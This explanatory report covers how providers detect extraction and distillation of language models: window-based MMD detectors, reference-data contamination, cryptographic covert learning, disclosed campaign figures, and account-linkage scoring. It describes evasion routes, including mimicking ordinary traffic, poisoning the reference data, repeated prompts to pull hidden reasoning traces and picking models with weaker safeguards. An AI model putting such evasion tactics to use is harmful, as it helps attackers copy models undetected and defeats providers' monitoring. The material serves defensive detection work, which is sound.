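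Mei and colleagues' "fundamental assumption" is that honest queries resemble the training data more than malicious ones do. They set the threshold so that 95% of honest queries passed. On four of five tasks no malicious queries got through, and on the fifth 11% did. (They count honest queries as positives, so their "false positive rate" is the share of malicious queries accepted.) When the honest images came from a different source than the training data, between 1% and 14% of malicious queries got through. For a large service, 5% of honest queries would be far too many to flag. They also acknowledge that attackers with many accounts remain a problem.

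These tests are hard to apply to a general-purpose language model. A road-sign classifier is meant for images of road signs, so a photograph of a cat is suspicious. But a chatbot's customers may legitimately ask about anything, so a query's distance from the training data is weak evidence of extraction.

### Comparing a window with ordinary traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, June 2026) describes a detector that uses the provider's own past traffic as the reference. The detector takes a window of traffic from one account, several accounts or the whole service. It converts each query into an embedding, then measures how far the window as a whole differs from past harmless queries. It needs no examples of attacks, but assumes that a copier's queries, taken together, cover a different mix of subjects and styles from everyone else's.

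The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect had already used for images. For two batches of embeddings, X with m members and Y with n, the estimate is

MMD²(X, Y) = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The function k, called a kernel, measures the similarity of two queries. It equals 1 when their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as the embeddings move apart. The formula adds the average similarity within X to the average similarity within Y, then subtracts twice the average similarity between X and Y. If the batches come from the same source, queries are about as similar across batches as within them, so the result is close to zero.

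As a small example, suppose each embedding is a single number, from 0 for small talk to 3 for advanced mathematics, and the similarity of two queries is k(a, b) = 2^(−(a−b)²). The similarity is then 1 for queries at the same point, 1/2 at a distance of one, 1/16 at two, and 1/512 at three. The reference batch is {0, 1, 2}. Its three pairs have similarities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16, which average 0.354. One incoming batch is {0, 1, 1} and another is {2, 3, 3}.

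| Incoming batch | Average within reference | Average within incoming | Average between them | MMD² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| {0, 1, 1} | 0.354 | 0.667 | 0.618 | −0.215 |
| {2, 3, 3} | 0.354 | 0.667 | 0.299 | 0.423 |

For the mathematical batch, the nine similarities between the batches add up to 2.691, so their average is 0.299 and the score is 0.354 + 0.667 − 2 × 0.299 = 0.423. The two incoming batches are equally varied internally, so their scores differ only because of how they compare with the reference. A score can be negative because this estimate averages zero for batches from the same source, with random variation in both directions.

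The detector sets its threshold using harmless traffic alone. It draws two random batches of harmless queries, computes their MMD², and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of these scores. When a new window T arrives, the detector compares it with L = 20 random harmless batches R₁ to R₂₀ and averages the results:

s(T) = (1/L) Σ MMD²(Rₗ, T)

It flags the window if s(T) > τ. The full version averages four kernels of different widths so that the result does not depend too much on any one definition of "similar". In one timing run, it took about 1.3 seconds per window.

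### Detection at different shares of attack traffic

The researchers built 14 pairs of attack queries and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods, which used medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template, and text from Wikipedia. The normal queries came from real chat logs and from standard language datasets such as film reviews and news stories. Each window held 1,500 queries, and the researchers varied the attacker's share. For comparison, they adapted several older methods to the same task, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of the normal data, adjusted for the spread of that data.

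| Method | Harmless windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100.0% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The 59.0% is an average of very different results. When attack queries made up 5% of the window, the detector caught every window that contained the templated questions, but only 4% of those that mixed Wikipedia sentences into questions from two reading-comprehension datasets. At a share of 10%, it caught 61% and 51% of windows for those two pairings of Wikipedia text with a dataset, and detection was almost perfect for the other twelve pairs. Detection depended mainly on how closely the attacker's text resembled the ordinary traffic.

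Window size mattered just as much. In a smaller test on five of the pairs, 74.4% of 1,500-query windows with 5% attack queries triggered an alarm, compared with 1.2% of 100-query windows with the same share. If a share ρ of a window comes from the attacker, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a pure attack, so a 5% share leaves 1/400 of the full signal. Larger windows make this signal easier to detect because the chance variation in harmless scores is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the window size. Detection therefore depends approximately on nρ², which is 3.75 for 1,500 queries at 5% and 0.25 for 100 queries at 5%. For 100 queries at 10%, nρ² is 1, and the measured detection rate was 4.8%.

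By the same rule, an attacker who supplies 1% of the traffic would be as easy to detect in a window of 37,500 queries as one who supplies 5% is in a window of 1,500. At 0.1%, the window would need 3.75 million queries. A provider can instead test only queries from suspicious accounts, which raises ρ, but a single account may send too few to fill a window. The accounts in Anthropic's figures, for example, averaged too few queries to fill even half a window.

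### Reading the false positive rate

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of harmless windows, yet the detector flagged 0.3%. The most likely reason is that the researchers set the threshold using single comparisons but applied it to averages. Each calibration score compares one random batch with one other, so it reflects chance variation in both. The score for an incoming window averages 20 comparisons, which removes most of the variation that comes from the reference batches. With many references, the spread of harmless scores should fall by roughly half, so averaged scores would rarely exceed a threshold that 5% of calibration scores exceed.

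The researchers' measurements fit this explanation. When they compared each window with a single reference batch, the false positive rate was 5.3%, almost exactly the nominal rate. With five reference batches it was 0.3%. The detector therefore produces fewer false positives than its nominal rate implies, but it also detects less extraction. In the test on five pairs, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, while false positives rose from none to 1.6%. A provider that wanted a true 5% rate could calibrate on averaged scores, though whether it should do so depends on how much harm false alarms and missed extraction would each cause.

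The 0.3% also comes from unusually favourable conditions. It amounts to about six of 2,100 harmless windows, and those windows were not independent. Fifty non-overlapping windows of 1,500 queries would need 75,000 queries, more than the researchers had set aside from most of these datasets, so many windows must have shared queries. More importantly, the harmless windows and the reference batches came from the same dataset, whereas real traffic changes when a school term starts or a large customer arrives with a new product. An MMD test cannot distinguish these harmless changes from those caused by someone copying the model. Khilar's group test had the same problem with harmless benchmark runs.

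### Failures on text and in the reference data

The older tests did badly when the researchers applied them to text without modification. PRADA flagged 51.6% of harmless streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so its alarms did not help identify clients who were copying the model. SEAT flagged 14.3% of harmless accounts and 15.0% of attackers' accounts. Both tests are designed to detect traces of altered images, but the text attacks used ordinary sentences and questions.

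PRADA's original rule assumes that attackers deviate from a normal distribution in one particular way, which was reasonable for the image attacks of 2018 but not for text. The researchers changed the rule to flag unusual scores in either direction, with limits based on harmless text. This change alone raised PRADA's average detection rate by 30 percentage points.

The new detector has a different weakness. It needs reference data free of attack queries. If someone is already copying the model while the provider collects queries it assumes are harmless, the copier's queries become part of what the detector treats as normal. The researchers tested this by mixing attack queries into the reference data. The table shows the share of windows the detector flagged.

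| Attack share in the reference | Harmless windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The last two rows follow from the formula. If the reference contains a share c of attack queries and the window a share ρ, the expected MMD² is proportional to (ρ − c)², so it depends only on the gap between the two shares. The detector flags around 60% of windows when the shares differ by five percentage points, whichever is larger, and almost none when they match. With 5% contamination in the reference, it therefore often flags clean traffic and almost never flags a copier whose queries steadily make up 5% of the window. It still flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries.

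A sudden jump in alarms on trusted traffic could thus be a sign that the reference is contaminated. The researchers recommend starting from trusted data, controlling updates and regularly checking the threshold against recent harmless traffic. These precautions conflict somewhat, because frequent updates keep up with changes in honest use but also give a patient copier more chances to get queries into the reference.

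The researchers also tested copiers who chose queries to look more like ordinary traffic, using a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. At a 5% share, this lowered detection from 84% to between 70% and 78%, depending on the method, but it also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76% to about 67%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the copier lost roughly a third of the benefit of copying. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still flagged every window. These results are encouraging, but they cover one small task and two fairly simple adaptations, and the researchers expect stronger attackers could do better.

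### A limit from cryptography

These tests leave open whether a better one could catch every copier. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved in *Covert Learning* that, for some simple models, no efficient monitor can learn anything useful from a copier's queries and the answers if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

The assumption is that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. A solver must recover a secret string of bits from many random strings, each labelled with whether it shares an odd or even number of 1s with the secret. Some of the labels are wrong. Ordinary algebra would recover the secret if every label were correct, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method works with the errors once the string is long.

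Canetti and Karchmer use this difficulty to disguise queries. A learner combines each query she cares about with a random-looking mask that only she can undo. The model answers the masked query, and she uses her knowledge of the mask to extract the information she wanted. To an observer who doesn't know the mask, her queries look like random strings of bits.

The formal guarantee is that an algorithm given only random examples of the model's behaviour can produce a fake transcript of all the queries and answers, which no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. A monitor therefore cannot work out anything from the learner's queries that it could not have worked out from random examples. Canetti and Karchmer prove this for noisy parity functions, which are essentially the labels in the problem above. Under a stronger version of the assumption, they also prove it for decision trees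 of moderate size, the type of model that Kesarwani and colleagues aimed to protect with their monitor. Canetti and Karchmer cite both that monitor and PRADA as examples of defences that such a learner could circumvent.

In the proof, the learner hides among users who send random inputs. This disguise is reasonable if honest users also send random inputs, but a bank's customers do not submit loan applications with random ages and incomes. For a language model, a random string of tokens would be gibberish, and a test that compares it with ordinary traffic would probably detect it at once. To apply the theorem to a chatbot, someone would first have to find masks that turn one natural-sounding question into another and still let the copier recover the answer. Canetti and Karchmer's methods also depend on the mathematical structure of parities and decision trees, and their proof gives no reason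 to think that a large language model has a similar structure. The disguise also does not hide how many queries someone sends, when they arrive or who pays for them.

Covert learning is also useful only when random examples are not enough to learn the model, because otherwise the observer could learn it too. Distillation of a language model can work with ordinary prompts, and a copier who uses them needs no cryptography. In that case, a test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between harmless and attack windows. This distance is 0 when the two follow identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. If it is 0.1, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 11% of attacks, whatever statistic it uses.

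Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived similar upper bounds for monitors meant to detect a different attack, in which someone repeatedly queries a classifier to find an input that fools it. They too found a trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

When someone is copying a language model, the distance between their queries and ordinary traffic depends on what they want to copy. Someone who wants one narrow skill, such as advanced mathematics, has to send many mathematics prompts, which separates their windows from ordinary traffic. Someone who wants a general imitation of the model's style can send the same mixture of prompts as everyone else, in which case a test of the prompts alone would do no better than chance.

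## Recognising large distillation campaigns

The large campaigns that providers have described mostly sought particular skills, such as programming and step-by-step reasoning, so their requests differed from ordinary traffic in fairly predictable ways. A laboratory that trains a model on the answers of another company's model needs many varied tasks and good answers to them, preferably with the reasoning included. It may also want a strong model to grade its own model's answers. An investigator can work out what traffic these needs should produce, then consider which honest customers would produce similar traffic.

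### Varied tasks in a fixed wrapper

A distiller's program tends to place a new task inside the same instructions every time. The tasks vary because a student model learns little from repeated answers to the same question, and the instructions stay the same because the answers need a consistent format for software to turn them into training examples. In the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, the operators' software added one fixed prompt to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning in a set format before answering.

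Distillers sometimes get the tasks from the target model as well. Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory known abroad as Z.ai, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. These are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Bulk requests for problems with answer keys are therefore another sign of distillation.

Each exchange costs money and puts an account at risk, so a distiller has good reason to focus on skills its own model lacks. The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 focused on coding, software tool use, and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out a long task). According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the US agencies' advisory describes thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

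An insurer that summarises every claim with the same prompt also sends requests that share a template and a subject, but it fills the template with its own documents, and its request volume follows the number of claims. A distiller's requests are more likely to contain text that reads like exam problems or programming exercises, and nobody appears to need the individual answers.

Busy coding agents are harder to distinguish from distillation campaigns. An agent sends the same long instructions with every request and works only on code, sometimes all night. But its requests usually build on one another, as it edits a file, runs a test, reads the error and edits the file again. Hundreds of unrelated projects in succession on a single developer's account would be much more unusual. The difference between linked and unrelated requests is becoming less useful, because distillers who want agentic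 skills now collect long sessions as well as single answers.

### Requests for reasoning

A distiller who wants a model's hidden reasoning traces has to ask for them in an unusual way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Google's best-documented case, in which an operator used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, partly by telling it to think in the same language as the user's question. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred from this that the operator wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google reports that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces. It does not say how many accounts were involved or over what period the prompts were sent.

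A company building a tutoring app in Portuguese might give Gemini much the same instruction, since its pupils need explanations they can read. The app's questions would follow a school syllabus, and pupils would reply to the explanations. But a general assistant for the Brazilian market would be as broad as the campaign Google describes, so breadth alone would not distinguish the two. A better sign of extraction would be repeated attempts to get the hidden trace when the visible explanation was already in the right language. The operator's location would not be enough to identify a campaign either, because Google Threat Intelligence Group found extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world.

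Failed extraction attempts can be as informative as successful ones. Anthropic's September report describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. The provider's records of such a case would show a burst of differently worded requests for the same hidden material, many of them refused, followed by a few of those wordings repeated at high volume. A security researcher testing whether Claude leaks its reasoning would also send a burst of varied requests, but would have little reason to repeat the successful ones at high volume.

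Captured reasoning can also return to the provider in later prompts. Zhipu passed Claude's traces through Claude again to clean them for training, and Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days in June. A provider that keeps its outputs could search new prompts for them. Many customers paste an earlier answer back in for editing, so a match would be suspicious mainly when the text had originally gone to a different account. Even then, a colleague might have shared it.

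### Marking another model's answers

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the student model's attempts. Tests can score code, but an essay or a legal argument needs a judge, and a strong model can do that job cheaply. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, one of the three laboratories in the February disclosure, had Claude grade answers against rubrics (written marking criteria). Zhipu and the electronics company Xiaomi also used Claude as a judge.

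When a distillation campaign uses a model to mark a student model's answers, the prompts are long and the responses are short, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. A request for a worked solution might contain 400 tokens and return 2,600, while a marking request might contain a 500-token rubric and a 1,500-token answer and return a 50-token score. A detector that looks for short prompts and long responses would miss the marking requests. The number of requests also grows quickly, because a student model that attempts 10,000 tasks eight times each needs 80,000 scores for a single pass.

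Many companies have legitimate reasons to use one model to grade another's answers, such as choosing a chatbot for customer service. They usually compare several finished models on a fixed set of questions and then stop. A reinforcement-learning run would keep submitting new groups of answers to the same tasks for grading, all from one model, and the scores should rise over days or weeks as that model improves. A company refining its own chatbot might also produce rising scores, but on a much narrower range of tasks.

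A campaign's main target can also be another provider's model. Anthropic found Zhipu collecting answers to cybersecurity challenges from another US company's best model and using Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic's traffic contained the grading but not most of the extraction, which is one reason the US agencies want providers to compare records.

### Moving to a newly released model

A better teacher model produces better training data, so a distiller can be expected to switch to a new model soon after its release. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic saw the switch because it had detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

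Enthusiasts and coding tools move to new models just as quickly as distillation campaigns do, and an evaluation firm may send thousands of questions on release day. A business with a working product tends to be slower, because it has to check that nothing breaks. A large group of apparently unrelated accounts would stand out if they all changed models in the same hour and carried on with the same kind of task.

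Distillers sometimes pass over the newest or strongest model for one they think has weaker safeguards. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese developers are turning to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. A fall in suspicious traffic at one provider could therefore mean only that the operators have moved to another.

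### The scale of the disclosed campaigns

Anthropic has published figures for eight campaigns, three in February 2026 and five in September. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 | – | – |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million | – | Hundreds |
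| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million | – | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million | Over 3,500 on the peak day |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
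| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | 860,000 | – |

The three February campaigns together used about 24,000 accounts and made just over 16 million exchanges. The five later campaigns made about 190 million. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have passed its February total in little more than four hours.

Some of this growth may come from better detection, since Anthropic strengthened its classifiers between the two disclosures. The February figures also have no stated period, so a growth rate can't be calculated from the two sets. Exchanges differ in how much of a task they cover. A worked proof counts as one exchange, while a coding agent may need dozens to fix one bug, so 151 million exchanges could represent far fewer tasks.

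The figures come from a company that competes with the laboratories it names, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records. The US agencies make similar accusations, which China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected as groundless. The two American accounts differ in places. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to its Opus models. Monitoring teams will probably find the patterns more useful than the totals.

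A campaign can be much smaller than Alibaba's and still be worthwhile. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these laboratories had collected. A detector tuned only on the largest campaigns could easily miss a campaign of 100,000 prompts, about the size of the one Google found.

### Exchanges per account

Dividing by the number of accounts shows how differently two large operations can look. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts:

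3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

That is one every 100 seconds, day and night. No one could type at that rate, although a coding agent could keep it up. Moonshot's ten-day operation passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts:

300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10) ≈ 5.6 exchanges per account per day

Someone planning a holiday with Claude might send more messages than that in ten minutes. The same calculation gives an average of about 13 a day for Xiaomi's campaign.

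Operators can get around a limit on each account by adding accounts. With a limit of c exchanges a day per account, an operator with A accounts can still send c × A. A limit of 500 would have held Alibaba's 3,500 accounts to 1.75 million exchanges a day, and the operators would have needed 6,000 accounts to get back to 3 million. The limit might not have stopped them for long, because they had one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

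No practical limit on requests per account would have helped against Moonshot's operation. If the requests were evenly spread, a limit of six a day would have let all of them through while cutting off almost every ordinary user. Anthropic published only the totals, so the spread may have been uneven. If a few hundred accounts sent most of the requests while the rest sat idle, a limit would have caught some of them, but the operator could have avoided it by using the idle accounts. The 30,000 exchanges a day become conspicuous only when the provider adds the accounts together, which requires knowing that they are connected.

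### Requests that began with real users

Moonshot's operation was also unusual because some of its requests came from its own customers. They believed they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model, but Anthropic found that the company was silently sending some of their requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did something similar with people who reached its models through certain coding tools.

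Traffic like this can lack most of the signs described so far. Real people wrote the requests, so the subjects vary and the volume probably rises and falls with the working day. Tests that compare prompts with ordinary traffic, such as the detectors built on text embeddings, would find little, except perhaps an excess of coding in DeepSeek's case. One remaining clue is an instruction telling Claude that it is someone else's product. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treat itself as a MiniMax product. Many honest businesses also give a model their own brand name, so the instruction is suspicious mainly when the brand belongs to a company that develops competing models.

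Xiaomi saved conversations between its customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude to generate training data. Most of this activity began as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending. Replayed conversations read naturally, but they may arrive complete or faster than a person could write them. Honest companies also replay old conversations to check whether a new model would handle them better, but these would normally come from one product and stop once the company had decided whether to use the new model.

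Some laboratories obtained other people's exchanges with the models instead of sending requests themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to harvest its customers' exchanges with American models. In such cases the prompts come from ordinary users and the copying happens on the intermediary's computers, so no test of the prompts can detect it. SenseTime's other traffic did reveal its distillation, because it used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. A request for help with such software is weak evidence by itself, since developers also distil their own models.

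A provider can often tell that traffic comes through a proxy network, but this does not show that the network's users are distilling its models. Access at as little as 10% of the official price attracts a much larger market than the few laboratories the US authorities worry about, according to ChinaTalk's *how to buy cheap claude tokens in*. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the customers. They may be breaking the provider's rules on regional access, but most of them are not building a rival model. Their traffic also makes distillers harder to detect. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

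### The US agencies' indicators

Three of the main indicators in the September 2026 advisory concern subscriptions: unusual ratios of subscriptions to usage, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and single subscriptions with the throughput of a large company.

The reason is that API customers pay for each token, whereas subscribers pay a flat fee for an allowance that can be worth far more. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, call these plans highly subsidised, and their research firm, SemiAnalysis, had earlier estimated that a $200 Claude plan can provide $8,000 worth of tokens. At that rate, 100 plans would cost $20,000 and provide up to $800,000 worth. The agencies found that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

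One simple way to calculate the ratio is to divide the API price of the tokens an account has used by its subscription fee. An occasional user of the $200 plan who uses $100 worth of tokens has a ratio of 0.5, while an account that uses the whole allowance has a ratio of 40. A distiller would want every account near 40 every month, because it pays the same fee however much of the allowance it uses.

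A thrifty programmer would also use up a subscription's allowance. On the website TokenPlans, *The allowance wall* collects complaints from people who subscribe to coding tools, including a warning that one $20 plan runs out in half a day. Megalaa and colleagues ran plans from nine companies to their limits for research. Someone monitoring those accounts would have seen new subscriptions go straight to maximum use, probably with similar registration details.

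The table lists the main indicators reported by Help Net Security and SecureWorld, alongside honest customers who could trigger them. The customers and the distinguishing evidence are illustrative.

| Indicator | Honest customer who produces it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | Coding agent working through a backlog | Related changes to a few projects; an end to the backlog |
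| High usage for the subscription fee | Programmer running several agents | One person's projects, not many strangers' |
| Maximum use by a new subscription | Research firm testing the plan's limits | A few accounts for a short time, under the firm's real name |
| Enterprise-scale throughput on one subscription | Start-up that has outgrown its plan | Willingness to move to a business contract |
| Coordinated behaviour across accounts | Students doing the same assignment | A shared school and deadline |
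| Sudden change in identifying metadata | Company that has changed its network provider | One lasting change, with the same work before and after |
| Frequent switching between models | Software that sends easy tasks to cheaper models | Switches that follow the difficulty of the task, not refusals or blocks |
| Very many queries on one topic | Evaluation firm or synthetic-data team | A fixed set of questions, or an agreement with the provider |

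None of this evidence is conclusive, and a careful operator can imitate some of it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) says that volume alone does not establish malicious activity, because large business workloads look similar. SecureWorld expects behavioural rules to produce both false positives and false negatives when separating distillation from benchmarking or heavy business use.

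An evaluation firm is perhaps the hardest legitimate user to tell from a distiller, because it can show nearly every sign of distillation. It uses a fixed template, asks for reasoning, has one model grade another, and starts work on the day a model comes out. Suppose it puts 2,000 questions to four models, five times each, for a total of 40,000 requests. The number of distinct questions stops growing at 2,000. A distiller who collects four answers to each task has sent 10,000 distinct tasks after 40,000 requests, and will keep adding more. A provider can plot distinct tasks against total requests and see whether the curve flattens. To do so, it has to strip out the template, which would otherwise make every request look alike, and keep the text or an embedding of each task.

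The curve would not flatten for a team using a model to write synthetic data, which is artificial examples for training or testing other software. A team that needs 100,000 invented customer complaints to train a small sorting program will keep requesting new ones in the same format until its budget runs out. The narrow subject would offer some reassurance. But a company with the provider's permission to distil difficult reasoning into a smaller model could send the same requests as an unauthorised laboratory. Such customers exist, since Google Cloud sells distillation as a service. To tell them apart, the provider has to check its agreements and verify the customer's identity.

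## Linking accounts run by one operator

To check a customer's identity, a provider first has to know which accounts the customer uses. The large distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts, usually through proxy networks, which Anthropic notes are also called "transfer stations". For each request, the network's software picks an account with unused allowance.

Suppose a network has 2,000 accounts and 300 customers, one of which is a laboratory collecting answers to programming problems. The network's software may send a student's essay question and one of the laboratory's problems through the same account, then send the laboratory's next problem through another. Each account ends up with a mix of many customers' requests, in which the laboratory's share is too small to stand out. A reviewer who opened one of these accounts might conclude that it belonged to a single person with unusually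 wide interests.

Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop such a network. Anthropic calls it a "hydra cluster" because its operator spreads accounts across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, and replaces any that are lost. According to Just Security, a journal of law and policy, the replacements appeared within hours. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them as a group.

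"Operator" can mean either the business that runs the accounts or the customer who writes the requests. Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Knowing who owned every one of those accounts would have led to the proxy network, not to any of the three companies. Payment, device and address records mostly identify whoever runs the accounts, while prompt templates and subjects are better evidence of who writes the requests. A monitoring team needs to group traffic both ways and should keep the two groupings separate.

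### Scoring a pair of accounts

Working out which accounts belong to one operator is similar to a problem in statistics, working out which records in two files describe the same person. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out the standard method, which a provider can apply to accounts.

The provider begins by choosing attributes that one operator's accounts tend to share and strangers' accounts do not. For each attribute it estimates m, the probability that two accounts with the same operator share it, and u, the probability that two strangers' accounts do. The weights are then

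log₂(m/u) if the accounts share the attribute, and log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if they differ.

Each additional point doubles the odds that the accounts have the same operator. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Attribute | Same operator (m) | Strangers (u) | Weight if shared | Weight if different |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment card | 20% | 0.001% | +14.3 | −0.3 |
| Network address | 25% | 0.05% | +9.0 | −0.4 |
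| Device | 20% | 0.02% | +10.0 | −0.3 |
| Sign-up within the same hour | 30% | 0.1% | +8.2 | −0.5 |
| Prompt template | 80% | 0.2% | +8.6 | −2.3 |
| Hours of activity | 70% | 5% | +3.8 | −1.7 |

A shared payment card is strong evidence that two accounts have the same operator, because strangers almost never share one. Different cards are very weak evidence that the operators are different, since an operator with thousands of accounts will use many cards.

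Suppose two accounts have different cards, addresses and devices, but signed up in the same hour, use the same template and are active at the same hours. Their score is 8.2 + 8.6 + 3.8 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 19.6. The provider then has to allow for the very low base rate of pairs that share an operator. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one operator runs 5,000 of the accounts and everyone else has only one, 12.5 million pairs share an operator, or one in 40,000. The provider therefore subtracts log₂(40,000), or 15.3 points, which leaves 4.3. The odds that the two accounts share an operator are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%.

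Suppose the template is the default text of a popular coding tool and 20% of pairs of unrelated accounts share it. Its weight then drops from 8.6 to 2.0, and the probability that the two accounts in question have the same operator falls from 95% to 17%.

The weight can also depend on how common the shared value is. If a fraction p of all accounts uses an address, the weight for sharing that address is roughly log₂(m/p). With m at 25%, the weight is 14.6 points for an address used by ten accounts in a million, and 3.6 points for a mobile network's address used by 20,000 in a million.

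Good estimates of m and u are hard to get. A provider can estimate m from networks it has already caught, but those may have been the careless ones. It should estimate u from accounts it trusts, because a large operator makes its own habits look common. If one operator runs 5,000 of a million accounts and they all use a template that nobody else has, a simple count puts the template's frequency at one account in 200 and understates its value as evidence of a link.

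### From pairs to clusters

Scoring all 500 billion pairs of accounts would be slow, so a provider would normally score only those that share at least one uncommon value. It can then draw a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins each pair that scores above a threshold.

The simplest way to cluster the graph is to group all accounts connected by a path of lines. This can recover an operator whose accounts have no single attribute in common, for example when A and B share a card and B and C share a device. But one mistaken line can merge two unrelated groups, and there are so many pairs that mistakes are common. Among a million accounts, a threshold that wrongly joins only two in every million pairs of unrelated accounts creates about a million false lines, an average of two per account. If those lines were scattered at random, about 80% of all accounts would fall into a single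 cluster, according to the random graph theory developed by Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. Real mistakes are concentrated around offices and popular tools, so the result would be less extreme, but clustering by paths still needs a very strict threshold. A safer rule is to look for groups with many lines inside them and few leading out, or to admit an account only if it has links to several members.

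People should then review the clusters. Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds, linking pairs above the upper one, leaving pairs below the lower one separate, and sending those in between to a clerk. Reviewers can look for an employer, school or software product that would explain the shared attributes. They can also remove one attribute, such as a shared template, and cluster again. If the cluster no longer forms, the accounts probably just belong to different people who use that template.

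### Accounts that act together

Social networks had to detect coordinated accounts earlier than AI companies did, because businesses were selling "likes" from thousands of fake users. In *CopyCatch* (2013), Beutel, Xu and colleagues searched Facebook for groups of users who liked the same pages at around the same times. Thousands of people may happen to like one popular page on the same evening, but the same group is much less likely to do this by chance on page after page.

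SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues described in 2014, compares users in pairs. It counts two actions as a match if they have the same target, such as a page or a network address, and happen within a short time of each other. The similarity of users i and j, with sets of actions Aᵢ and Aⱼ, is

|Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ| / |Aᵢ ∪ Aⱼ|,

the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions in the two sets together. SynchroTrap then clusters the users who are most alike. In one month at Facebook and Instagram it found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 large campaigns.

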